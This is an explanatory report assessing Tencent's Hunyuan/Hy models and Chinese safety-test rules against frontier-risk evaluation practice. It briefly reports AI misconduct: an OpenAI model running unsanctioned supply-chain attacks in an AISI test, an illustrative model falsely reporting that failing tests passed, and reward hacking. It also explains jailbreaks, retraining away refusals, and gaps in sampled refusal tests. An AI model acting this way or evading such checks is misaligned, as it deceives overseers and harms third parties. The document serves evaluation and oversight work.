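# Safety practice and frontier-risk evaluation in Tencent's Hunyuan models

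## The Hunyuan models and what counts as a frontier-risk evaluation

Hunyuan is a family of AI models from Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging app WeChat, a large games business and a cloud service. Tencent shortened the name to Hy in 2026. Some of the models produce images, video and 3D objects, but questions of severe risk mainly concern the language models, which answer questions, write software and, in the newest version, operate a computer through its screen and command line. Tencent lets anyone download many of them.

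A frontier-risk evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm through dangerous capabilities, deception or loss of control. For example, it might test whether the model can break into a company's network. "Safety" tests also include checks that a chatbot avoids insults, so developers and regulators cannot tell from a good safety score alone whether a model was tested for severe risks before release. In November 2026 Tencent said it had tested Hy4, its current flagship, for cyberattack and biological risk. Older statements that no Hunyuan model has had such an evaluation are therefore out of date, though how much the Hy4 tests establish is a separate question.

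### The models since 2024

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 and followed it in 2025 with Hunyuan-TurboS and Hunyuan-A13B. It also published four much smaller models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which Tencent trained along similar lines to A13B. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count gives a rough idea of a model's size.)

After rebuilding its infrastructure in late January 2026, the company released Hy3 preview on 23 April, the finished Hy3 on 6 July and Hy4 preview on 28 August. Tencent reported that Hy3 has 295 billion parameters, of which it uses 21 billion for each word or word fragment (Tencent, 2026), and that Hy4 preview has 770 billion (Tencent, 2026).

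Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November as a service, inside its own products and through other companies' platforms. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) listed the downloadable model and a system card as still to come. Tencent released the downloadable model on 20 November with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) reported that Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper version, had become downloadable on 18 November.

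Hy4 and Hy4 flash were still Tencent's newest language models at the start of December 2026. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026), dated 27 November, covers a later release, but that model generates 3D objects. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the Hunyuan team is investing heavily in further training methods and wants its next model to be much bigger, so any assessment of Hy4 may soon be out of date.

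### What Tencent publishes with a model

Tencent writes several documents for a release. The technical report tells researchers how the company built the model and how it scores. The model card is for developers who intend to run the model, and it appears on the download page. The card for *Hy4 Preview* is typical. Its headings include an introduction, benchmark scores, installation, retraining and the licence, but there is no heading for safety. The "known limitations" it lists are that the model spends too long reasoning about complex tasks and checks its own work too often.

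The download folder for Tencent's *Hunyuan-4B-Instruct*, one of the small 2025 models, contains a licence, a separate notice file, and model cards in English and Chinese. Tencent released most downloadable Hunyuan models before Hy3 under its own community licence, while Hy3 and Hy4 use Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

Developers report a model's safety tests in a safety evaluation card, or system card, so this is the natural place to look for a frontier-risk evaluation. Tencent also issues press releases, which are useful for dates and for what the company wants people to know, but usually contain little detail about method.

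Tencent made Hy4 preview downloadable twelve weeks before it published the safety evaluation card for Hy4, a closely related model with the same parameter count. The card is still informative, but it cannot have influenced the decision to release the preview.

A company may run a test and not publish the result, so a model card with no safety heading is stronger evidence about what Tencent disclosed than about what it did.

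### Open weights, and why refusals do not last

A model's weights are its trained parameters. A model has open weights when a company publishes them, so anyone can copy the files, run the model on their own machines and train it further.

Those same numbers also produce the model's refusals. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, including whatever that text contains about chemistry or software flaws. Later the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to such requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the earlier learning in place. A person who holds the weights can reverse the change by training the model on examples in which it complies. This takes far less training than the model originally needed, because it has no new subject to learn.

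A company that keeps its model's weights private can also filter prompts and responses, keep logs and close accounts. These defences do not come with a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot recall that copy if someone later finds a problem.

Retraining is also a large part of why open weights are useful, since it lets a hospital or a bank adapt a model to its own work. Tencent supplies a complete retraining pipeline with Hy4 preview, and the Hy4 release includes similar resources. Someone can use the same tools to remove a model's refusals. For the largest models, the main obstacle is hardware. Tencent's sample setup for Hy4 preview runs a compressed version on eight graphics processors, and retraining needs more hardware than running the model does. The small models don't have this obstacle, as the 4-billion-parameter version takes up 8.45 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

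Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, which is harder to undo because an attacker has to supply the missing material. Tencent says it did something like this with Hy4, and *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) describes limits on the cybersecurity data used to train it.

How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. The best evidence on cyberattack skills comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023 whose first two years of research covered more than 30 advanced systems. In its internal tests during 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by six to ten months, and AISI later measured narrower gaps. It cautions that those measurements cover progress up to February 2026 and do not predict whether open-weight models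 will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since. Still, a lag of months is short enough that a result on a closed model today is a reasonable guide to what to test for in the next open one.

### Five kinds of test

A **content-safety test** checks whether a model's answers contain forbidden or harmful content. The tester gives the model a fixed list of direct prompts, such as a request for a joke that demeans an ethnic group, and counts the unacceptable answers. Chinese rules require such testing before a public launch, so this is the kind of test that appears most often in Chinese documents.

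A **jailbreak test** measures how well a model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model declines to write a fraudulent message from a bank, the tester asks again, presenting the message as a line in a play, and records whether the model now writes it. The result is a good deal more informative about actual risk for a closed model, where refusal is one of the barriers between the user and the capability, than for a model with open weights, because an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need a jailbreak.

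A test for a **dangerous capability** measures whether a model could give material help in causing severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons work, if it did not refuse. For example, the tester may give the model a simulated company network and see whether it can take control of it. Content-safety scores do not predict the result. A model that refuses every harmful question on a list may still be a very able attacker once someone removes the refusals, while a weak model may produce offensive text without being able to attack anything. Good evaluators therefore measure the two separately, even within the same evaluation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, for example, that AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comprised cyber benchmarks, simulated attacks and a separate assessment of safeguards.

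**Deception** means that a model misleads people about its actions, aims or abilities. For example, a model repairing a program might run tests that fail and then tell the user that they passed. If the log plainly shows the failure, the tester can count this as deception. If the model misread the log, it is an honest error. Much of the difficulty in designing tests for deception is telling the two apart, and figures on factual accuracy do not help with this. In its launch announcement for Hy4, Tencent reported that the model's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, had fallen from 12.95 per cent in the preview to 7.2 per cent in internal tests. That is a welcome improvement in reliability, but it has no direct bearing on whether Hy4 misleads people about its own conduct.

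**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. A small-scale example would be a model that keeps deleting old files after being told to stop. Testers look for early signs of this in simulations, where a model can overstep without hurting anyone. In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of this type on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software on which others depend) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A capability test alone could not have shown this, because a model that can attack a supply chain will not necessarily do so without permission.

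The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an *anquan* evaluation may concern forbidden content, the protection of user data, defence against hackers or human control over AI. Similarly, *shengwu anquan* can mean biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents, or biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse. Tencent writes "biosafety" in the English announcement of Hy4's safeguards, where a British or American laboratory would more likely write "biosecurity". An evaluation's measurements are therefore a better guide to its subject than its heading.

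### Six questions for every document

With these distinctions in hand, a reader can put the same questions to any technical report, model card or safety evaluation card.

1. **Did the developer name the risk?** "Harmful content" may include fraud and insults and leave out biological weapons altogether. A risk that nobody names is one that nobody has promised to look for.
2. **Did anyone test the model for it?** Limiting the training data or training in refusals is a precaution. It may be a good one, but only a test shows whether it worked.
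3. **Did the testers give the design and the numbers?** The least one needs is the task, the number of attempts, the tools and budget the model had, and something to compare the result with.
4. **Did they run the test with safeguards removed, or after retraining the model?** For open weights this question probably counts for more than any other, since the people most likely to cause harm will not use the model as its developer shipped it.
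5. **Did the developer set a risk threshold beforehand?** A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Without one, a company can look at almost any result and call it acceptable.
6. **Did outsiders check?** Developers have money riding on a release, and they may also simply lack the expertise to build a hard test.

### The questions applied to a 2026 evaluation

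AISI's cyber testing of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, shows what good answers look like. The comparison with Tencent is useful partly because neither OpenAI model has open weights.

According to its abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, aims to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way into a well-designed company network on their own. The exercise has no bearing on biological risk or deception, which need separate evaluations.

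Testing took place on a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for attack exercises. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small and weakly defended company. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. A series of harder ranges followed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), of which Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that its builders left no weak path for a model to find, although they had done so in earlier ranges.

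The published design is detailed enough to critique. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal was to gain administrator control over the research section, and it received no further guidance.

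| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved in no run | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was beyond a recent model from the same company, which a success rate alone would not show.

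GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but that does not prove it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). All the runs also used one network, Zero Energy, so the results are better evidence about that network than about company networks in general.

Zorz reports the weaknesses AISI listed in its own test. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. These are substantial weaknesses, and they all made the range easier to attack than a well-defended real company. Other limits may have led the test to understate the risk. AISI thought that better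 supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled and stated that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. The figures therefore overstate what OpenAI's customers can easily do. A test under these conditions would come much closer to describing an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can disable the safeguards too. It would still not show the worst case, because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to be better at attacks, which goes further than disabling safeguards.

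The risk threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI stated this definition before Astra's release and said that its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November. AISI considered that its own results support the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mostly evidence about the second condition, since a single simulated network cannot show what a model would do across many real critical systems.

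OpenAI could respond to the rating by strengthening its safeguards and security controls, and then sell access to the model. A developer that publishes weights does not have that option after release. For its threshold to have any effect, it has to test the model and compare the result with the threshold before publishing the weights.

The exercise's strong point was outside checking. A government body ran the test, the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Another evaluator, Irregular, had tested GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows success on hard challenges rising from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". The gap between the models is in the same direction as on Zero Energy but much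 smaller, which is a good reason to want more than one outside test.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which only OpenAI could have provided. Outsiders can examine Hy4 without special access from Tencent because its weights are public. AISI says it expects to test frontier models from other laboratories in future.

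## Checking the content-safety and jailbreak tests

Before Tencent can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to show the authorities that the chatbot rarely produces forbidden content. Chinese rules specify this test in detail, including the number of questions, so a reader can work out what a pass means without seeing Tencent's results.

### Registration and the national standard

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023. Under the measures, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register (often translated as "filing"), which includes submitting a safety assessment. This plainly covers a general-purpose chatbot with a large audience.

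TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the first detailed instructions for this assessment. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a provider could run the assessment itself or hire a third party. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for checking its legality.

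A national standard now serves the same purpose in more detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, but not Tencent.

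Tencent released all its 2026 models after the standard took effect. Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, dates from the period of the TC260 document.

Both texts regulate services. They define a provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Publishing model weights fits this definition poorly, although the "etc." leaves regulators some room to include it. Tencent's duty to test therefore comes mainly from running its chatbot Yuanbao and selling access to its models, and much less clearly from releasing Hy4's weights. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded Hy4 weights becomes a provider itself and needs its own assessment. The 2024 document also required such a company to use a foundation model already on file with the regulator, but the final standard omits this requirement.

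### The test, step by step

The provider starts from a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, age or health. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets, and seven concern individuals' rights, including privacy, reputation and physical or mental health. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information.

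The provider then writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870. The bank must cover every language and kind of output the service supports, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

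Next, testers ask the model at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions and read the answers. They also draw at least 1,000 questions for an automatic check, which uses keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The standard applies this pass mark to the model's direct output, before further processing. This makes the test relevant to open weights, because a downloaded copy of Hy4 also comes without the filters Tencent can put around its own service.

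A separate test checks refusals, using two more question banks. The first contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions that the model must not refuse, so it cannot pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs, as well as gender and health.

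| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Only the 90 per cent figure is in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The sample sizes and refusal rates were requirements in the 2024 document, so the final version is formally a little less strict, though the numbers are the same.

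The provider must also check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 of the 31 risks. The appendix also requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable, and an automatic check of at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must be acceptable.

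The standard requires providers to reassess a service after an important model update and keep a record. If Tencent follows it, the company should have a record of an assessment for each major change of model in Yuanbao. Providers must also tell users about a service's limitations, but they don't have to publish their test scores. Outsiders can tell from a service's registration that the authorities accepted it, but not whether the model scored 91 or 99 per cent.

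### How a model can pass and still answer a very harmful question

A provider that does the minimum has 2,000 questions and draws 1,000 of them. The model can answer 100 badly and still pass, since 900 out of 1,000 meets the 90 per cent pass mark. This mark applies to all the questions together, and no risk has its own.

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 questions concern invasion of privacy, and that the model answers all of them badly but handles everything else well. A random half of the bank will contain about ten of the privacy questions, so the model will score about 99 per cent. Even if all 20 were in the sample, it would score 98 per cent. The model could fail completely on five risks of this size and still pass, because it would score 90 per cent even if all 100 of those questions were in the sample.

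The refusal test is stricter but has a similar gap. Suppose that 20 of the 500 must-refuse questions concern the promotion of terrorism. A sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and the model can answer up to 15 of the 300 and still pass. A model that answers every terrorism question and refuses all the others would pass this test about 95 per cent of the time.

The problem is worse for biological weapons, because none of the 31 risks mentions them. A provider could file a question about making one under terrorism, national security or danger to another person's health, but it does not have to write such a question. If it writes just one, the manual sample misses it half the time. If the question is sampled and the model gives a full and correct answer, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as for an insult about someone's home province.

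A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question on one try and answer it on another. The standard does not require testers to repeat a question. A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 will usually look safe on a single try, but someone who makes the request 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Sampling more answers would not help much, because with 1,000 answers, chance moves the overall score by less than two percentage points in either direction. The greater uncertainty is in the questions, which the provider writes, and the rules on size and coverage do not stop it from writing easy ones. However, a 10 per cent failure rate on this question bank does not mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong, because the questions are about the 31 risks and most people use a chatbot for homework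 and emails.

### The 2024 passage on deception, self-replication and weapons

The official Chinese document from February 2024 contained one passage on severe risks. In its general provisions, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The passage covers much of what a frontier-risk evaluation would look for.

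The passage had no accompanying test. It is in chapter 4, and the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, which deal with training data, models, safety measures, and question banks and keyword lists. A provider could therefore complete the assessment report without considering whether its model could deceive anyone.

The final standard drops the 2024 passage, which is therefore not a current rule for Chinese chatbots. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued a text that goes from definitions straight to training data, with no chapter of general provisions, and none of its later clauses mentions deception, self-replication, malware or weapons. The drafters give no reason. One plausible explanation is that the final version pairs its requirements with methods for checking them, and compliance with an instruction to "exercise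 caution" is hard to check.

The final standard adds one check on hidden behaviour, requiring providers to regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are concealed triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular input appears. This is a sensible precaution against sabotage, but it would not reveal a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training. The assessor checks only that the provider has a detection plan and records of using it.

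The training-data checks don't fill the gap either. They screen for content such as incitement, discrimination and privacy violations, so a virology textbook would pass.

A Chinese registration therefore doesn't show whether anyone tested a Hunyuan model for severe risks. A company may do more than the standard requires, as Tencent says it did with Hy4.

### Filtering in Yuanbao

Yuanbao is Tencent's chatbot for the general public. Commercial services like it often add a second layer of defence to the model's trained refusals, according to *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks in several languages.

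The standard requires part of this second layer. Providers must screen what users type, using keyword lists, classifiers or other means, and suspend the service for people who keep entering illegal or unhealthy content. The 2024 document set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the final version lets each provider set and announce its own limit. Providers must also watch for attacks on the model and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

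These clauses set out what Tencent has to do in Yuanbao, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it does it. To check the defence against malicious input, an assessor reviews the provider's documents for a monitoring system, a detection plan and logs, but does not have to attack the model. The question banks do not have to contain jailbreaks either, so a provider can meet the standard with direct questions alone.

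Red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures, goes beyond that minimum. A company's claim that it red-teamed a chatbot is informative only if the company also reports the version tested, the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and whether the filters were on. For Yuanbao, the company would also need to name the underlying model, because Tencent added DeepSeek's models to the app in February 2025 and a test of Yuanbao is not necessarily a test of Hunyuan.

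For Hy4, readers can look for such details in the safety evaluation card. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, the card gives the evaluation methods, the results and the known risks, and is meant to help developers understand the model's limits. Tencent told the outlet that this continued its practice of publishing safety information together with its models. That description is generous, since the weights of Hy4 preview had already been public for twelve weeks. At the November launch, Tencent presented the coming card as part of its commitment to responsible open-source development. Publishing a card with every set of weights, including previews, would be better evidence of that commitment.

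The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, build in a module that screens answers and keeps logs, and send out updates. These rules are reasonable for a phone maker selling an assistant, but they do little when someone downloads the 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan model to a laptop, because the download includes the weights but not the module.

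### Why content-safety tests are still worth having

A good part of the Chinese list covers harms that can arise from everyday questions. Most people will never ask a chatbot about pathogens, but they may well ask about a medicine, a neighbour or a job applicant, and the answer can hurt someone if it is wrong, defamatory or prejudiced. A model with no dangerous capabilities can still cause all of these harms, and testing it on a cyber range would not reveal them.

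The test is also quick and cheap enough for a small company, which can put a few thousand questions to a model in days. AISI's hardest cyber range, by comparison, took five months to build. Regulators can therefore expect developers to run the test on every public chatbot and repeat it after every important update. The limit on needless refusals is particularly good, because a developer that measures only harmful answers can improve its score by making the model refuse harmless questions too.

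The score is hard for a foreign reader to interpret, mainly because it combines protection from harm with political control. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 150 concern subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. A model can lose points for a frank answer about Chinese politics and gain them for protecting someone's medical records, and the overall score does not separate the two. Results for each risk would be far more useful than the total.

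### Jailbreak results

A jailbreak test starts from questions similar to those in a content-safety test and adds attempts to get around a model's refusals. JailBench, a Chinese-language benchmark from early 2025, includes both kinds of test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as linked to the "Basic Requirements" and starting with 540 harmful prompts that a model should reject. An automatic system then turns each prompt into 20 jailbreaks, for a total of 10,800. Chinese providers already have to run tests close to the original set, but the official procedure leaves out what the jailbreaks measure. Across 13 widely used models, including ChatGPT, JailBench's prompts succeeded more often than those of earlier Chinese benchmarks. Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still sound.

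*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) shows more clearly how large the difference can be. The researchers tested seven versions of small open-weight models from Meta (Llama), Huawei (Pangu) and Alibaba (Qwen). They gave each one the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common English-language test set, first directly and then with jailbreaks. The figures are for models without added defences.

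| Model | Safe answers to direct requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 13.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% | 59.4 |

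Five of the seven models give safe answers to more than 95 per cent of direct requests, the figure the Chinese standard uses for refusals. None reaches 90 per cent under jailbreaks. The direct scores are also a poor predictor of how the models rank under jailbreaks. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are about four points apart on direct requests but 40 points apart under jailbreaks.

The "Think" versions, which reason at length before they answer, do much worse than the ordinary versions of the same models. Hy4 preview also reasons before answering, so testers would need to report the reasoning setting they used with any jailbreak score for a Hunyuan model.

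The table shows how far such scores can fall, but it includes no score for Tencent because none of the seven models is a Hunyuan model. The Tencent models most similar to these seven are the small ones from 2025, which have up to 7 billion parameters. Hy4 is about a hundred times larger, so extrapolating to it would be guesswork. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists seven systems in its full title, including products from Alibaba and ByteDance but none from Tencent. However, anyone with suitable hardware can test a Hunyuan model in the same way, since the weights are public.

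An average over many jailbreaks also tends to make a model look safer than it is. When the same researchers compared types of attack on Pangu-Embedded-7B, some were far more effective than others. A real attacker would keep using the ones that work, so the result for the most successful type is closer to what a determined person could achieve.

Even a perfect jailbreak score is evidence only of how reliably the model refuses. Testers count an answer as unsafe if it contains harmful material, usually without checking whether its instructions would work. A weak model may look safer than it should because it misunderstands a complicated request and produces something harmless.

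Jailbreak scores can rank open-weight models in the wrong order of risk. Suppose one model knows a great deal about attacking computer networks and refuses 99 per cent of jailbreaks, while another knows almost nothing about the subject and refuses half. If Tencent offers the first model only through Yuanbao, its refusals are a real barrier. But if the weights of both are open and someone retrains them to stop refusing, only the model with the better score would help an attacker.

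## Reading the technical reports and model cards before Hy4

Tencent wrote three technical reports and five model cards for its main language models from November 2024 to August 2026. It mentions safety training in some of them and a red team in one, but their text contains no safety test scores.

### Hunyuan-Large

*Hunyuan-Large* (2024), the Tencent Hunyuan team's paper on its 389-billion-parameter model of the same name, mentions safety twice. The first mention is about the text for the model's initial training, which the team filtered for writing quality, educational value and toxicity. The team also anonymised private data and "other harmful data".

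The last phrase is puzzling because removing names makes a medical record less harmful but leaves instructions for making a poison intact. The team may have deleted such material or may never have looked for it, and the wording is consistent with either.

The second passage concerns the later training, in which the model learned from more than a million example answers. The team stresses "data security" and says it is striving to ensure that the model "aligns with human values under most circumstances". To choose the examples, the team had a grading model score each one for accuracy, relevance, completeness, usefulness and clarity, and human annotators checked that answers followed the expected pattern. The team does not mention harmfulness as a criterion for either check. It also trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, but does not say whether a harmful answer counted as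 worse.

The results cover 19 benchmarks for the base model and 13 for the finished one, plus three sets of tests on long documents. These test general knowledge, reading, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but none tests safety. The conclusion praises the model's performance and expresses hope for a positive social impact. Only the acknowledgements and references follow, with no discussion of limitations or risks.

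The team names toxicity and some unspecified harm but reports no test for either, so outsiders have no test design or results to check. It also reports no run with the safeguards removed and does not mention a risk threshold.

Tencent goes further in the model card than in the report, stating that extensive experiments "validate the practical effectiveness and safety of Hunyuan-Large". The tables below that sentence contain almost exactly the same benchmarks as the report, plus one extra test of common sense. The results are decent evidence of effectiveness but no evidence of safety.

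### Hunyuan-TurboS

*Hunyuan-TurboS* (May 2025), from the same team, contains more information about safety than any other document before Hy4. The team sorted three million training examples into 13 topics, the last of which is safety. It used nearly 1,000 safety categories to check the examples' coverage, a classifier to identify risky data, and a red team to attack the model to uncover "security flaws".

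In a later stage, the team trained TurboS on pairs of answers, one safer than the other. It found these pairs with classifiers and with rules of thumb for recognising refusals. It also built a panel of judge models, which compared TurboS with other Hunyuan models on six qualities, including harmlessness.

This plausibly describes real safety work. The nearly 1,000 categories are much finer than the 31 risks in the Chinese standard. But the team names none of them, so the list may include biological weapons, or it may mostly cover types of offensive language.

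The red team is the only sign of adversarial safety testing in these documents, and it is only partial evidence that anyone tested the model. Tencent doesn't report how many attacks the red team tried, what share succeeded or which version of the model it attacked. Tencent mentions the red team while describing training data, which suggests that the main purpose was to find weak spots and write new examples for them. That is good practice, but it is different from measuring the safety of the finished model. The results also omit the judges' harmlessness scores.

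TurboS had one outside check, on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. After 4,863 votes, TurboS ranked seventh of 239 models. The votes measure popularity, and a voter who wants an answer may well prefer the model that gives one, even when a refusal would be safer.

The leaderboard lists TurboS as proprietary, so Tencent could also protect it with filters.

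### Hunyuan-A13B and the small models

Tencent did publish the weights of A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2025, so it could rely only on the model's trained refusals when others ran it. Yet *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) contains less about safety than the TurboS report. Safety is one item in a list of twelve kinds of training, and the item repeats the TurboS report's description of classifiers and refusal rules almost word for word. It does not mention the safety categories or the red team.

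The team may have reused the earlier material, as it says it did for the pipeline that prepared the initial training text. A shorter description does not mean that the team did less. Readers still have no safety results to assess. The main comparison covers 21 benchmarks, from olympiad mathematics to the use of software tools, and none concerns safety.

A13B can answer quickly or reason at length first, and the team reports separate capability scores for the two modes. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model scores 27.4 in the fast mode and 63.9 in the slow one. Refusals could differ between modes too, as they did for the small Huawei and Alibaba models whose reasoning versions were jailbroken more often. The table comparing the two modes would have been more useful if it had included a refusal rate for each.

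Both 2025 reports contain two further details relevant to severe risks. One is that during training, the team ran model-written code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to outside files or networks, to keep harmful code from doing damage. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, including some that would count as an early loss of control. The team does not discuss whether a model ever tried to get around the restrictions, though this would have been useful to know.

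The other detail is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. The team took steps against it for all three models. For A13B it also left out multiple-choice and true-or-false problems, so that the model could not earn rewards by guessing. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader without doing the task may later falsely claim success, so this is the closest the reports come to discussing deception. The team describes only its countermeasures and does not say how often reward hacking occurred.

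Tencent's card for the four small models of July 2025 sorts its benchmarks into seven topics and has no row for safety. It covers retraining at length, with a data format, configuration files and the commands to run. It also compares compressed copies of the models with the originals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 60.1 before compression and between 60.0 and 60.1 afterwards. The card has no similar comparison of whether the compressed copies still refuse harmful requests, though Tencent could have tested this by running a list of such requests through them.

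This card does not seem to have a longer document behind it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry, generated in April 2026, covers the 7-billion-parameter model and lists no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet (a description of the training data). The index rates the model card as having the necessary detail, but this is a rating of openness, which a card can earn without mentioning safety.

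### The three cards of 2026

Tencent published the weights of Hy3 preview on 23 April 2026 and called it the strongest model it had shipped. The model card has no safety section. None of the 20 benchmarks in its table for the base model tests safety, and it groups the finished model's results under reasoning, the use of long and messy instructions, and coding and agents. Tencent also reports excellent results in China's high-school biology olympiad as evidence of general reasoning ability, but the card does not discuss whether skill in biology might also be a risk.

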